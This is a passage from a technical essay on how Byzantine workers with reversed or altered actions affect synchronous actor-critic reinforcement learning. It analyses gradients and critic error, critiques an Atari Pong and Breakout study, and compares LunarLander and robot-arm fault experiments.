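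The weights multiply over several steps. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) describes the resulting gradient estimate as unbiased but extremely noisy, because it contains a product of many weights that may have no upper limit. Truncating the product limits the noise but can introduce a large bias. Even methods that need only one weight per sample can become unstable when an occasional weight is large. *IMPALA* (2018), a distributed actor-critic system designed for experience from policies other than the current one, also truncates its weights.

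The weight for a single action also does not correct for which states the worker visits. A reversed worker sees the states that a reversed policy leads to, but the theorem requires the states that the actual policy visits. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that standard off-policy actor-critic methods use the sampled states as an approximation, because the samples do not show how to average over the right ones. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same approximation by dropping the gradient of Q. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (2021) restores the correct gradient with an extra weight for each state, and says that the key difficulty is estimating that weight.

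All of these methods also require b. Fan and colleagues use importance weights in their algorithm, but to correct for changes the server makes to the policy within a round. If the server treats a faulty worker as healthy, it sets b equal to the policy, so the weight is 1 and corrects nothing. If the swap were known, the server could usually undo it.

### A third action

The threshold of 1/2 holds for two actions but can be lower when there are more. Suppose moving right is worth 1, moving left −1 and doing nothing 0.9, and reversed workers swap right and left but leave "do nothing" unchanged. If one worker in 16 is reversed and workers record the actions they chose, the effective value of moving right in the average gradient is 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875. Doing nothing is still worth 0.9, so it becomes the best action. The ranking changes once the fraction of reversed workers, f, exceeds 0.05,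 which is a tenth of the two-action threshold.

The damage in this case is slight, because the policy gets 0.9 instead of 1. The reversed worker makes the shared policy favour actions whose results don't depend on the joystick's direction.

Even where the best action stays the same, learning can slow down by more than an eighth. If the logits follow the exact gradient, the probability of the best action a* changes at the rate

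$$\dot\pi(a^*) = \pi(a^*)\Big[\pi(a^*)A(a^*) - \sum_a \pi(a)^2 A(a)\Big],$$

an equation that also appears in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which studies policy gradients under imperfect rewards. The sum shows how the other actions interfere. A fairly good action that the policy already prefers can grow at the best action's expense.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.8, so that moving right remains best even with the fault, and the current probabilities are 0.2 for right, 0.1 for left and 0.7 for doing nothing. Without a fault the bracket is 0.068 − 0.0656 = +0.0024, so the probability of moving right rises slowly. With one reversed worker it is 0.0455 − 0.0686 = −0.0231, and the probability falls for a while. The sign changed easily in this example because the fault-free bracket was already close to zero. Still, a policy that has partly settled on a mediocre action may take considerably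 longer to leave it than one would expect from the 14% figure.

### Longer games

In longer games, the fault could in principle do more harm, because early mistakes change everything that follows. But the mixture formula limits how bad its best policy can be. Let θ* be the weights that maximise J, and let θ′ maximise the mixture. Since θ′ does at least as well as θ* on the mixture,

$$J(\theta^*) - J(\theta') \le \frac{f}{1-f}\,\big[J_\sigma(\theta') - J_\sigma(\theta^*)\big].$$

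The bracket cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Pong scores range from −21 to +21, a difference of 42 points. If J is the final score and f is 1/16, the best policy for the mixture scores at most 42/15, or 2.8, points below the best policy for the normal game. So if a single reversed worker ruins training, training must have failed to find the mixture's best policy, because that policy still plays well.

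Suppose a game has two possible moves at each step and gives a reward of 1 only if five moves in a row are right. If the policy chooses the right move with probability p each time, a healthy worker succeeds with probability p⁵, and a reversed worker, which makes the opposite move, succeeds with probability (1−p)⁵. At p = 0.3, a healthy worker succeeds about once in 400 games and the reversed worker about once in six. With 15 healthy workers and one reversed worker, the reversed worker collects about 82% of all the rewards, and its record credits them to the wrong moves.

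With one reversed worker in 16, the gradient in this game is positive if p is above 0.337 and negative if p is below it. If p starts below that value, exact gradient ascent moves it towards 0, where the reversed worker always wins and the other 15 always lose. This is a local maximum of the mixture, with an average return of 1/16. The other maximum, at p = 1, has an average return of 15/16.

*On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2025) analyses one softmax policy trained on the average return of workers whose environments differ. Earlier research had shown that in a single task the gradient has a minimum length that depends on how far the policy is from the best return, so training cannot stop at a bad policy while the best actions keep a reasonable probability. The paper proves that the average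 over different tasks can lack this property even when each task has it. In the five-move game, for example, the gradient is zero at p = 0.337, although the policy is far from its best return. The paper also shows that the best common policy may have to be random or change over time, which is never necessary in a single task.

They prove that training gets close to the best average return, but the remaining gap depends on how much the environments differ, measured as the largest difference in transition probabilities between any two workers. In a deterministic game where right and left lead to different states, a single reversed worker raises this measure to its maximum of 2. The guarantee is then of little practical use, and it is the same for one reversed worker as for eight. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* instead adds up each worker's distance from the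 average. With 16 workers, this sum is 3.75 when one is reversed and 16 when eight are.

An untrained policy offers some protection against the trap in the five-move game. If it gives every action the same probability, a reversed worker visits each state as often as a healthy one. If the policy also has a separate logit for each state and action, the reversed worker's gradient contains the same numbers as a healthy worker's, with the entries for swapped actions exchanged, so the two gradients have the same length. Even if they point in opposite directions, the average keeps 87.5% of its size, as in the two-action game. That is therefore the worst-case figure at the start of training for any number of actions and steps. A neural network meets these conditions only roughly, and they stop holding as training makes some actions more likely than others.

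### How one worker could outweigh fifteen

When gradients are averaged, one Byzantine worker out of 16 cancels the other 15 if its gradient points opposite to the average healthy gradient and is 15 times as long. More generally, if a fraction f of the workers is Byzantine, their average gradient must be (1−f)/f times as long as the healthy average to cancel it. A worker that only takes wrong actions cannot choose the length of its gradient, but the game may still produce one that long.

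The five-move game does so at p = 0.3, where the reversed worker's expected gradient is about 30 times a healthy worker's. Rare rewards can have a similar effect on single batches. In the one-step game at p = 0.05, a healthy worker that misses the reward contributes 0.0025, while the reversed worker contributes −0.0475, 19 times as large. All 15 healthy workers miss in 46% of batches, and each of those batches moves the policy slightly in the wrong direction. A single hit contributes 0.9025 and makes up for many such batches, so the long-run average gradient is still 87.5% of what it would be with no reversed worker.

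Late in training, the imbalance could come from the states that the workers visit. Healthy workers mostly visit familiar states, where a good policy strongly favors one action. At p = 0.99, the contribution p(1−p) is about 0.01. The reversed worker keeps reaching states that good play avoids, and the policy may never have learned what to do there. If p = 0.5 in those states, the contribution has a size of 0.25, about 25 times as much.

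But a longer gradient does not necessarily oppose the others. If the policy stored separate parameters for each state, gradients from different states could not cancel, and the reversed worker would damage the policy only in states that no other worker visits. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so a large update from an unfamiliar state also changes behaviour in familiar ones. The theorem does not determine whether this change is harmful. Finding out would require measuring the lengths of the workers' gradients and the angles between them during training.

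### The shared critic

A2C's shared critic makes errors in a worker's advantage harder to follow. It learns from the states and rewards of all 16 workers and predicts a single value for each state, although the same state is worth more to a healthy worker than to a reversed one. The critic's training doesn't use the recorded action, so recording the executed action doesn't protect it.

The prediction V(s) for the starting state mainly causes noise. Suppose a rally in Pong will end within five steps, and the next move does not affect the result but the four after it decide the point. A healthy worker will win (+1) and a reversed one will lose (−1), but the correct advantage of the next move is zero for both. If healthy and reversed workers reach this state in proportion to their numbers, the critic predicts 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875. Ignoring the discount, the calculated advantage is then 0.125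 for the healthy workers and −1.875 for the reversed worker, whatever the move was.

When chosen actions are recorded, these errors cancel on average, but as Sutton and colleagues point out, a term that depends only on the state can still greatly change the variance of the gradient estimate. Here the squared errors total 15 × 0.0156 = 0.23 for the healthy workers and 3.52 for the reversed one, so the reversed worker supplies 94% of the extra noise. A mistaken prediction can also reduce noise, as a slightly low one does for healthy workers in the one-step game at p = 0.9. The rally is the more serious case, in which the value depends mostly on which kind of worker is playing.

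An error in V(s′), the predicted value of the next state, does more damage to the advantage r + V(s′) − V(s) than an error in V(s), because V(s′) depends on the action. For example, a paddle position near the edge of the screen might be worth 0.6 to a healthy worker and −1 to a reversed one. The reversed worker often drives its paddle to the edge, so it might account for half of all visits to that position, and the critic would then predict −0.2. If a healthy worker correctly moves there from a state with a predicted value of 0.5, its advantage should be 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, but the server calculates −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 and makes the correct move less likely.

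More samples do not remove this error, because it consistently favours some actions over others. It also enters through the healthy workers' samples, which make up 15/16 of the batch. The mixture formula does not include the error, since it assumes correct advantages for each worker's own game. The reversed worker's influence on the prediction for a state depends on its share of the visits to that state, and that share can be far above 1/16.

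Sutton and colleagues prove in their second theorem that a learned critic still gives the exact gradient when its form matches the policy and its training has converged on returns and states that come from following that policy. Their critic estimates Q instead of V, but either kind needs suitable data. Experience from a reversed worker violates the condition on the data even if the critic fits that experience perfectly.

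Bootstrapping, which trains the critic on its own predictions, adds a further distortion. A critic trained on complete returns would learn the average of the healthy and reversed values. A critic that learns from one step at a time instead averages over both kinds of worker at every step, as though a healthy worker might become reversed at its next move. This is equivalent to learning in the imaginary environment, with visit shares as weights, and in the two-move game it lowered the value of perfect play from 0.94 to 0.88. The difference could be much larger over a long rally. A2C uses up to five real rewards before adding the critic's prediction, so it falls somewhere between the two.

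### What the theory predicts

If workers record the chosen actions, one permanently reversed worker in 16 should slow learning but not stop it. By the simplest estimate, learning would take 14% more updates, or more than that if the policy is drawn towards a mediocre action. If training reaches the mixture's best policy, the final score in Pong should be within 2.8 points of the best possible. If workers record the executed actions instead, learning should even be faster, based on the one-step game, but only while the critic is accurate.

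A complete collapse needs a further cause. The reversed worker's gradients might be about 15 times as long as the others' and opposed to them, or the policy might drift into a region where reversed play earns most of the rewards. The shared critic might also mislead the healthy workers. Or the run might have been close to failure even without a fault, so that a small disturbance was enough. Zhao and colleagues report that Pong training with one permanently reversed worker did not improve at all, so at least one of these causes, or one that the theory leaves out, must have contributed.

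## What the Atari experiments found

Most of the evidence that one worker's wrong actions can stop a whole group from learning comes from a six-page conference paper that Zhao and colleagues published in *Procedia Computer Science* in 2020. They ran their experiments on two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by destroying bricks.

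### The training runs

Zhao and colleagues trained on both games with the A2C cycle from the first section, using 16 workers that each took 5 steps per update. A full run had 10 million steps, or 125,000 updates, with 625,000 steps from each worker. For each game, they trained a reference policy without faulty workers and then repeated the training with reversed actions.

In the first Pong test, one worker reversed its actions throughout the run, and the policy failed to improve. The paper concludes that a single Byzantine worker, 6.25% of the group, is enough to prevent the system from learning a working policy.

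The next experiments used intermittent reversal to look for the largest share of wrong actions that training could tolerate. In Pong, training failed at 20%, succeeded with slight instability at 10% and looked much like the reference run at 5%. Breakout was more fragile, with training failing at 10% and producing a result the paper calls acceptable only at 2.5%. The paper bases these judgments on plotted learning curves, and its text gives neither final scores nor a numerical criterion for "acceptable".

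### What the percentages measure

In the plots, "10% of byzantine actions" means 10% of the Byzantine worker's own actions, although the labels say "of the total". In one Breakout run labelled 10%, a single worker reversed half of its steps in one update out of five, which is 10% of its actions. Each of the 16 workers supplies only 6.25% of all actions, so one worker could not produce 10% of the total even by reversing every step.

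The paper's introduction also uses the smaller denominator, in the phrase "a single agent having 2.5% of its actions wrong". Percentages are added across faulty workers, so two workers with 5% each count as 10%. The results would also contradict each other under the larger denominator, because Pong would fail with 6.25% wrong actions but learn with 10%.

Dividing the reported figures by 16 gives the share of wrong actions among all actions:

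| Reported share | Share of all actions | Wrong samples, on average | Pong | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (permanent) | 6.25% | 5 per update | No improvement | No result stated |
| 20% | 1.25% | 1 per update | Failure | No result stated |
| 10% | 0.63% | 1 in 2 updates | Slight instability | Failure |
| 5% | 0.31% | 1 in 4 updates | Close to the reference | No result stated |
| 2.5% | 0.16% | 1 in 8 updates | No result stated | Acceptable |

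The figures are averages partly because half of 5 steps is 2.5. A worker would have to reverse two steps in some updates and three in others, or decide each step at random, and the paper does not specify which.

When wrong samples are counted as a share of all samples, the intermittent faults are more surprising than the permanent one. One wrong sample in a batch of 80 stopped the agent from learning Pong, and one in every 160 was enough to stop it from learning Breakout.

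Atari training can usually cope with more disturbance than this. In the experiments of *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), the simulator ignored the agent's command with probability 0.25 at each frame and repeated the previous frame's action. The agent chose a new action every four frames, so after a change of command the old action continued for about a third of a frame on average, or 8% of the four frames. This was a standard simulator setting, and the agents trained with it for 100 million frames. The comparison is loose because a slightly late command does less damage than an opposite one, the agents used Q-learning instead of A2C, and the delay affected all their experience equally. Still, it suggests that failure at 0.63% or 1.25% needs a special explanation.

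### Details that affect the interpretation

Zhao and colleagues leave out several details that would help find that explanation. The most important is whether the workers recorded the action they chose or the one they executed. If they recorded the executed action, any damage must come from the critic, from large individual gradients or from the unusual states the workers visit.

The paper also does not say how many times each run was repeated with different random seeds, or which workers' returns the curves show. If the curves show the average of all 16 workers, a successful policy would still produce a high return. For example, if 15 workers won every game of Pong by 21 points and the reversed worker lost every game by 21, the average would be 18.4. But if the program plotted only the faulty worker's games, the curve would stay at −21 even though the shared policy had become perfect. This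 would be an odd choice, but it could happen by accident if the program logged only one of its 16 games.

The horizontal axis causes a smaller problem because it counts episodes, which in Pong are complete games to 21 points. As the authors point out, better players have longer episodes, so two runs of 10 million steps can contain different numbers of episodes. After the same number of episodes, a good run may have had more training than a bad one.

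The list of reversed actions is also incomplete. The paper names only the swap of RIGHT and LEFT, and it counts five actions in Pong, while the simulator's documentation and *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) list six. If the faulty worker did not also swap RIGHTFIRE and LEFTFIRE, those commands would do the same thing in all 16 games, and the policy could avoid the fault entirely by steering with them. A complete failure to learn would then be even harder to explain. For Breakout, the paper does not specify whether the worker swapped "fire" with "do nothing". FIRE starts the ball moving, so this swap would interfere with a different part of the game than steering.

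The paper's conclusion describes robot arms that learn to reach for an object while their sensing and movement are inaccurate. The Atari experiments include nothing like this. The text may have come from the manuscript of another paper by the same authors, *Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The mismatch doesn't invalidate the Atari runs, but it suggests hurried editing, and the paper ends without discussing its own results.

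### The collapse against the prediction

In the simplest model from the previous section, with two actions and the chosen action recorded, one permanently reversed worker shortens the average gradient by 12.5%. After 125,000 updates, the policy should have learned about as much as a fault-free policy has after 109,000. This delay could look like a failure to learn only if the reference policy learned the game in the last eighth of its training.

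The predicted effect of the intermittent faults is very small. Reversing a share s of all actions multiplies the gradient by 1 − 2s. This leaves 97.5% of the gradient in the Pong run that failed at a reported fault rate of 20%, and 98.75% in the Breakout runs that failed at 10%. Training should have needed about 2.6% more updates for Pong and 1.3% more for Breakout.

The optimiser might remove even this small effect. Many A2C programs use RMSProp, which divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a gradient that is always 12.5% shorter produces almost the same step as the full gradient. Zhao and colleagues do not name their optimiser, but no common one would make training fail completely because the gradient was slightly shorter.

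The early timing of the failure in Pong is even harder to explain than its severity. As long as an untrained policy chooses all actions with equal probability, a reversed worker plays like the others, so it doesn't mislead the critic and its gradients are about as long as theirs.

Critic error, additional noise and unequal gradients therefore all start near zero and grow as the policy develops preferences. They could explain a policy that improves and then collapses or gets stuck halfway, but they are a weaker explanation for one that never improves. They remain possible even then, because an untrained network does not choose its actions with exactly equal probability and can drift towards one action while still losing nearly every point. Still, because the failure appears early, it is more important to check whether the fault caused the failure at all.

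Pong scores can stay near the bottom of the scale even without a faulty worker. In *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), an A2C agent training alone scored −20.3 after 200,000 steps and −20.1 after 700,000. The runs by Zhao and colleagues used far more experience, so this result does not show that their failed run merely needed more time.

Pong is also sensitive to settings. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained 16 parallel actors with A3C on six Atari games. Five games shared the same settings, but for Pong the researchers made one RMSProp constant ten times as large because learning was then much more stable. This constant keeps the optimiser from dividing by a number close to zero, so a larger value prevents very large steps when recent gradients have been tiny. Gradients may well be tiny early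 in Pong, when the critic predicts that it will lose every point and is nearly always right. If Zhao and colleagues used an unfavourable setting, their reference run may have succeeded only narrowly, and a small disturbance may have been enough to make the next run fail.

The Pong results give some reason to believe that wrong actions, and not only bad luck, contributed to the failures, even if they did so by upsetting a run that was already fragile. The paper plots seven Pong runs, including the reference, and the two that failed had the two highest shares of wrong actions. If two failures had occurred at random among the seven runs, the chance of their being those two would have been 1 in 21. This figure is rough because it assumes that each curve shows a single run, and because the authors chose the later settings after seeing the first failure.

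### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. Ten runs with one permanently reversed worker and ten fault-free runs would be enough, provided that all twenty use the same settings and the plots show only the healthy workers' returns. If all ten faulty runs failed and all ten others succeeded, the probability of that split by chance would be 1 in 184,756. With only one run of each kind, a single failure unrelated to the fault is equally likely to occur in either run. The same experiment should store the chosen action in one set of faulty runs and the executed action in another, because the theory predicts different results for the two.

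To test for critic error, the experimenter could give the critic the worker's number as an input. The critic could then learn that a position is good for 15 workers and bad for the sixteenth, so all of them would get accurate advantages without losing any samples. If the policy now learns, the shared prediction caused the failure. The critic should have its own network, because with shared layers its errors also change the policy directly. For example, the A2C settings in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) give the critic's loss a weight of 0.5 in the training objective. A further run could use the faulty worker's samples to train the critic but leave them out of the policy gradient. If learning still fails, bad predictions are enough to cause the failure.

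To test whether noise was the obstacle, the server could average ten successive batches before each update while the workers keep the same policy. The expected gradient would stay the same, but its random error would shrink by a factor of about 3 (the square root of ten) if the batches are independent, and by less if they are correlated. If noise was the obstacle, the policy should learn in the same number of updates, though it would need ten times as many steps. If the expected gradient itself points the wrong way, averaging more batches cannot help. Adding more workers would also reduce noise, but Assran and colleagues found that larger A2C groups fail more often even without faults, so that result would be hard to interpret.

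Logging the length of each worker's gradient at every update, and its angle to the average of the others, would test whether unequal gradients explain the result. If the reversed worker's gradient never came near 15 times the healthy average in the opposite direction, that would rule out the explanation. If it did, the next run should shorten the faulty worker's gradient to the median length of the others. Shortening also reduces noise, so that run should be compared with the one that averages ten batches. If training recovered only in the run with shortened gradients, their length would be the likely cause.

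Another test would start the fault late, with one worker beginning to reverse its actions after the policy already wins at Pong. If the policy keeps winning, the danger lies in the first part of training. If it collapses, the early failure in the Atari study and the late one may have different causes. Zhao and colleagues ran none of these tests, and their results are compatible with several of the explanations.

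### Whether only the total share matters

The paper also concludes from the intermittent faults that what matters most is the total fraction of wrong actions, "and not how they are introduced in the system". One worker with 10% wrong actions should then do about as much damage as two workers with 5% each.

The Pong results fit this claim. Three runs had a combined share of 10%, including one with two faulty workers and one with four, and all three learned with slight instability. For Breakout, the text lists three runs at 10% as failures, including one with a single faulty worker and one with four, but it does not mention the run with two workers at 5% each. That run may also have failed and been left out by mistake, but if it succeeded, it is evidence against the claim.

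There is a good mathematical reason to expect the claim to hold approximately under plain averaging. Let h be the expected gradient of a fault-free batch, and let d be the change in it if every action in the batch were wrong. Assume that each wrong action affects only its own sample. A batch with a share $s_t$ of wrong actions then has the expected gradient $h + s_t d$. After K updates with a small learning rate η, the weights have moved by about

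$$\eta \sum_{t=1}^{K} (h + s_t d) = \eta K (h + \bar{s}\, d),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average share. Which updates contained the wrong actions, and which workers took them, no longer appears in the result.

In the two-action game with the chosen action recorded, d is −2h. One worker among 16 that reverses 5% of its actions in every update therefore reduces total progress over 20 updates by the same amount as one that behaves correctly for 19 updates and reverses every action in the twentieth. The first worker reduces every update to 99.375% of its normal size, so the 20 updates achieve as much as 19.875 fault-free ones. The second leaves 19 updates unchanged and reduces the last to 87.5%, which also adds up to 19.875.

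The formula treats h and d as constant, although they change whenever the weights change. The resulting error is small over 20 updates out of 125,000, unless the policy is near a threshold like the critical probability in the previous section's five-move game. In that game, a policy just above the threshold learns to win and one just below it learns to lose. A short burst of wrong actions could push a policy across the threshold, while the same number spread over a longer time might not.

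The assumption that each wrong action affects only its own sample is more doubtful, because several wrong actions in the same game can interact. Suppose the policy in the five-move game always chooses correctly. If the worker reverses each move with probability 5%, it wins 77% of its games. If it reverses every move in one game out of 20, it wins 95%. One mistake is enough to lose this game, so spreading the mistakes over more games does more damage.

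In Pong, longer bursts of wrong actions may often do more harm than isolated errors. A paddle that moves in the wrong direction for one step can usually return on the next, while several wrong steps in a row may take it out of reach of the ball. The Atari runs could hardly detect this effect because they barely varied the length of a burst. In the runs that divided the wrong actions among two or four workers, each faulty worker reversed half the steps of an affected update, as the single faulty worker did in the runs at 5% in Pong and 10% in Breakout. Dividing the wrong actions mainly changed how many games contained bursts and how often the bursts occurred.

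A stronger test would compare a group of 16 workers in which one always reverses its actions with a group in which all 16 reverse one action in 16 at random. In both groups, 6.25% of actions are wrong. If the paper's claim is right, the second group should fail at Pong as completely as the first. The two-move game in the previous section suggests the groups would differ, because spreading out the errors lowered the average return of perfect play.

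### Timing in a LunarLander experiment

The averaging argument also depends on wrong actions occurring in typical states. In Pong, the harm from a reversed command depends on how close the ball is to the paddle. Random faults average over all distances, but an attacker could reverse commands only at particular distances.

Zheng and Chen (2026) studied the effect of timing with a different kind of interference in *When to Intervene?*. They used LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land gently and a return of 200 counts as success. Ten of the 30 workers were Byzantine and took the actions the policy chose but altered the updates they sent to the server. Zheng and Chen varied the states in which the interference applied and measured how much return the final policy lost compared with fault-free training.

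The paper's main comparison gives a loss of 36.65 with interference in all states, 91.99 in a random 5.7% of states and 148.17 in a selected 5.7%. Interfering less often did more damage, and the choice of states seemed to matter as well. But the figures come from different numbers of runs. The first and last are medians over three versions of the task, and the middle one comes from a single version. The detailed results give a less tidy picture:

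| States with interference | Loss in version 0 | Loss in version 1 | Loss in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −4.28 | 36.65 | 49.78 |
| Random 15% | −15.89 | 50.01 | 273.79 |
| Random 5.7% | 91.99 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random, 7.2% on average (separate test) | 197.86 | 59.25 | 90.64 |
| Selected, 5.7% on average | 148.17 | 137.48 | 370.59 |

A negative loss means that the policy did better with interference than without it. In version 0, the only one tested under all the conditions, the losses were −4.28, 91.99 and 148.17, in the same order as in the main comparison. In the separate test of that version, however, interference in random states did more damage than interference in selected ones. The results of the two tests with similar random shares differ by 106 points, nearly twice the gap between 91.99 and 148.17. Interference in selected states did more damage in the other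 two versions and on average (218.75 against 115.92), so selected states probably matter, but three versions provide little evidence of how much.

The contrast with interference in all states is more consistent. Interfering only in the selected states caused a larger loss in all three versions, even though these were only about one state in 18. For this kind of interference, the total share of states affected does not determine the damage.

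That does not refute the claim about wrong actions in A2C, because the two systems differ in more than the kind of fault. In this comparison, the 30 workers were split into five groups that each trained a policy, and the five policies voted on every action. Each group also used the filter of Fan and colleagues instead of the plain average. A filter may reject one update and accept another, so the effects of several faults don't add up as they do in the formula above. Zheng and Chen also tried the selected interference with all 30 workers training a single policy through the plain average, which is closer to the Atari setup. In that test, the interference did not harm training on LunarLander, and the final policies scored 57 points higher on average than those from fault-free training.

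## Why the failure belongs to the group

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the whole group failed to learn when one worker reversed its actions in its own copy of Pong, even though it did nothing to the other 15 games. Four ordinary features of synchronous training connect that worker to the rest.

All workers act from a single set of weights, so a healthy worker has no separate policy to fall back on when the shared one gets worse.

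The server's average does not depend on which worker delivered which sample. The update therefore cannot move the policy one way for the 15 healthy workers and another way for the sixteenth.

Every worker downloads the resulting weights, so even a worker that has executed every command correctly receives weights that the faulty worker's 5 samples helped to determine.

Every worker then uses the changed policy to collect its next samples. Only 5 samples in each batch come from the faulty worker, but from the second cycle onward all 80 come from a policy that the faulty worker has influenced. Ordinary supervised learning has no such loop, because a worker's labelled photographs stay the same whatever the network learns from them. Fan and colleagues give this as one reason defences built for supervised learning can't simply be reused here.

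The loop can leave healthy workers unable to correct the policy. In the five-move game from the section on the averaged gradient, only five right moves in a row earn a reward, and the policy makes each right move with probability p. If each of the 15 healthy workers plays one game per round, together they win about once in 27 rounds at p = 0.3, once in 208 rounds at p = 0.2 and once in 6,667 rounds at p = 0.1. The workers function perfectly throughout, but as the policy drifts, their records contain less and less evidence that could correct it.

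So any effect the faulty samples have on the policy reaches every worker. The four features alone don't determine how large that effect is.

### A reversed worker on its own

If the permanently reversed worker left the group and trained alone, recording the actions its policy chose, it would only have to learn relabelled actions. If a policy π plays Pong well on a normal joystick, a policy that swaps π's LEFT and RIGHT choices earns exactly the same return on a joystick with the two directions reversed.

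The relabelled task is no harder to learn. The last layer of the network has one row of weights for each action, and training starts from random values. Exchanging the rows for RIGHT and LEFT gives an equally likely starting network. Every update of the reversed worker then matches an update of a healthy worker with those two rows exchanged. Any learning curve is therefore equally probable for both workers, and nobody could find the fault from the scores. Even if the swap covers every action, so that 100% of this worker's actions are wrong, it learns as well as a healthy one.

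When the reversed worker shares a policy with one healthy worker in the two-action game, their expected gradients are p(1−p) and −p(1−p), which cancel. Each worker would have learned the task alone, but together they learn nothing because every policy earns an average of 0.5. Someone would have to check the wiring diagram to find out which worker is faulty, since their data don't show it. With 15 healthy workers, the reversed one still pulls the shared policy towards one that is wrong for them, with the weight given by the mixture formula.

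This all depends on the record. If the lone reversed worker records the action it executed, its critic learns to predict its actual average reward, 1−p. It records "good" with probability 1−p and an advantage of p, and "bad" with probability p and an advantage of −(1−p). The expected gradient for the good action's logit is

$$(1-p)(1-p)\,p + p\,(-p)\big(-(1-p)\big) = p(1-p),$$

the same as for a healthy worker. The policy learns to choose the good action, and the joystick then delivers the bad one. The worker's own reward falls towards zero while its policy becomes ideal for any normally wired worker. With this kind of record, in the one-step game at least, the reversal hurts the worker that has it and not the group.

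Relabelling also works only if the swap is permanent. A lone worker that reverses each action with probability u can earn at most the larger of u and 1−u in the two-action game. At u = 0.5 every policy earns 0.5, so the worker has nothing to learn. A lone worker is therefore worse off with 50% wrong actions than with 100%, because it needs its choices to have predictable effects. A third action could partly make up for this, since the worker can still learn to do nothing if doing nothing has a reliable value of 0.9. But unlike a permanent swap, random reversal does damage even before any pooling.

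### When the group does worse than one worker

A group that learns more slowly than it should hasn't necessarily failed. A reasonable place to draw the line is where a healthy worker would do better by training alone. Let T be the number of steps that each worker takes, and let J be the return of a policy on a normally wired worker. Collective learning has failed at T if

$$\mathbb{E}\,J(\theta^{\text{group}}_T) < \mathbb{E}\,J(\theta^{\text{alone}}_T).$$

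In the comparison, the lone worker gets T steps, not 16T, because a worker deciding whether to join can contribute only its own play. The lone worker should also get a learning rate that suits its smaller, noisier batches. T must be finite because a lone healthy worker with unlimited time may reach the best possible policy, and then even a tiny compromise in the group would count as failure.

The two-action game gives a rough idea of where the line lies. If a fraction f of K workers is reversed, the averaged gradient shrinks to 1−2f of its healthy length, while averaging over K equally noisy workers divides the noise by √K. Compared with a lone worker, the group's ratio of signal to noise is

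$$(1-2f)\sqrt{K}.$$

For 16 workers, this is 4 with no faults and 3.5 with one reversed worker. It falls to 1 with six reversed workers, where joining brings no advantage, and to 0.5 with seven. By this estimate, a healthy worker is much better off staying in a group with one reversed member.

The Pong collapse doesn't settle whether that is right, because Zhao and colleagues didn't train a lone worker for comparison. Each of their workers took 625,000 steps. In another study, described in the previous section, a lone A2C agent was still losing nearly every point after 700,000 steps. The group clearly did worse than 16 healthy workers, but it may have done no worse than one healthy worker training alone.

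Fan and colleagues compared a group of ten workers, three of them Byzantine, with one healthy worker running the same algorithm. They used three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a two-legged robot run (HalfCheetah). The undefended server averaged all ten gradients. It used either GPOMDP, a standard policy gradient estimator, or SVRPG, which reuses earlier gradients to reduce noise. After each iteration, they tested the server's policy on ten episodes. The curves show the mean return over ten runs with different random seeds, and a dotted line marks the single worker's performance.

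| What the three Byzantine workers did | HalfCheetah | CartPole and LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Sent random vectors | Worse than one worker | Worse than one worker |
| Took random actions | No convergence | No convergence |
| Multiplied their correct gradient by −2.5 | Worse than one worker | No convergence |

Both algorithms gave these results, so by the criterion above, collective learning failed in every case. Seven healthy workers with three faulty ones did worse than a single healthy worker.

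This is expected for the multiplied gradients. Their average contains −0.05 times the healthy signal, and if the workers' errors are independent, its noise is about half that of a single worker (√(7 + 3 × 2.5²)/10 ≈ 0.51). The server's updates are therefore noise with a slight bias in the wrong direction.

The failure with random actions is more surprising. CartPole has only two actions, so a random worker executes the policy's choice half the time, and only about 15% of all actions are wrong. If the workers recorded the policy's choices, the random workers would contribute nothing on average, and the signal-to-noise ratio should still be about 0.7 × √10, or 2.2 times a lone worker's. Recording the executed actions instead could explain the failure. CartPole gives a point for every step that the pole stays up, so returns are always positive. If the baseline subtracted from them is too low,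 a positive advantage A remains, and a random worker pushes the logit of an action with probability p by A(½ − p) on average. This pulls the policy towards choosing each action half the time, as the random worker does. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

These results show that a group with faulty workers can do worse than a worker training alone, and that this wasn't a fluke of one run. They don't show that it happens with one faulty worker in 16, or with reversed actions. They also support the claim that the failure depends on how the group combines its experience, because the same number of healthy workers learned well alongside the same kinds of fault when the server filtered the gradients.

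### Robot arms with different errors

Real-world faults are often milder than a full reversal. In *Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 30 simulated robot arms trained one shared policy to reach for an object in a bin. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The policy received nine numbers giving the gripper's position and orientation and the object's position relative to the gripper, and it output a small displacement in three directions and a wrist rotation. An attempt succeeded when the gripper touched the object or came within 8 mm of it.

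Some of the arms had sensing or movement errors. A fixed sensing error added the same amount to all nine inputs, and a fixed movement error shifted the gripper along one axis.

| Error | Arms affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, fixed at 5 mm | 5, 15 or 25 | Converged |
| Sensing, varying between 5 and 10 mm | 5, 15 or 25 | Converged, less steadily with 15 or 25 |
| Movement, fixed at 5 mm | 5, 15 or 25 | Converged |
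| Sensing, fixed at 15 mm | 15 | Converged |
| Movement, fixed at 15 mm | 15 | Did not converge |
| Sensing or movement, a different offset for each arm between 5 and 25 mm | 25 | Did not converge |

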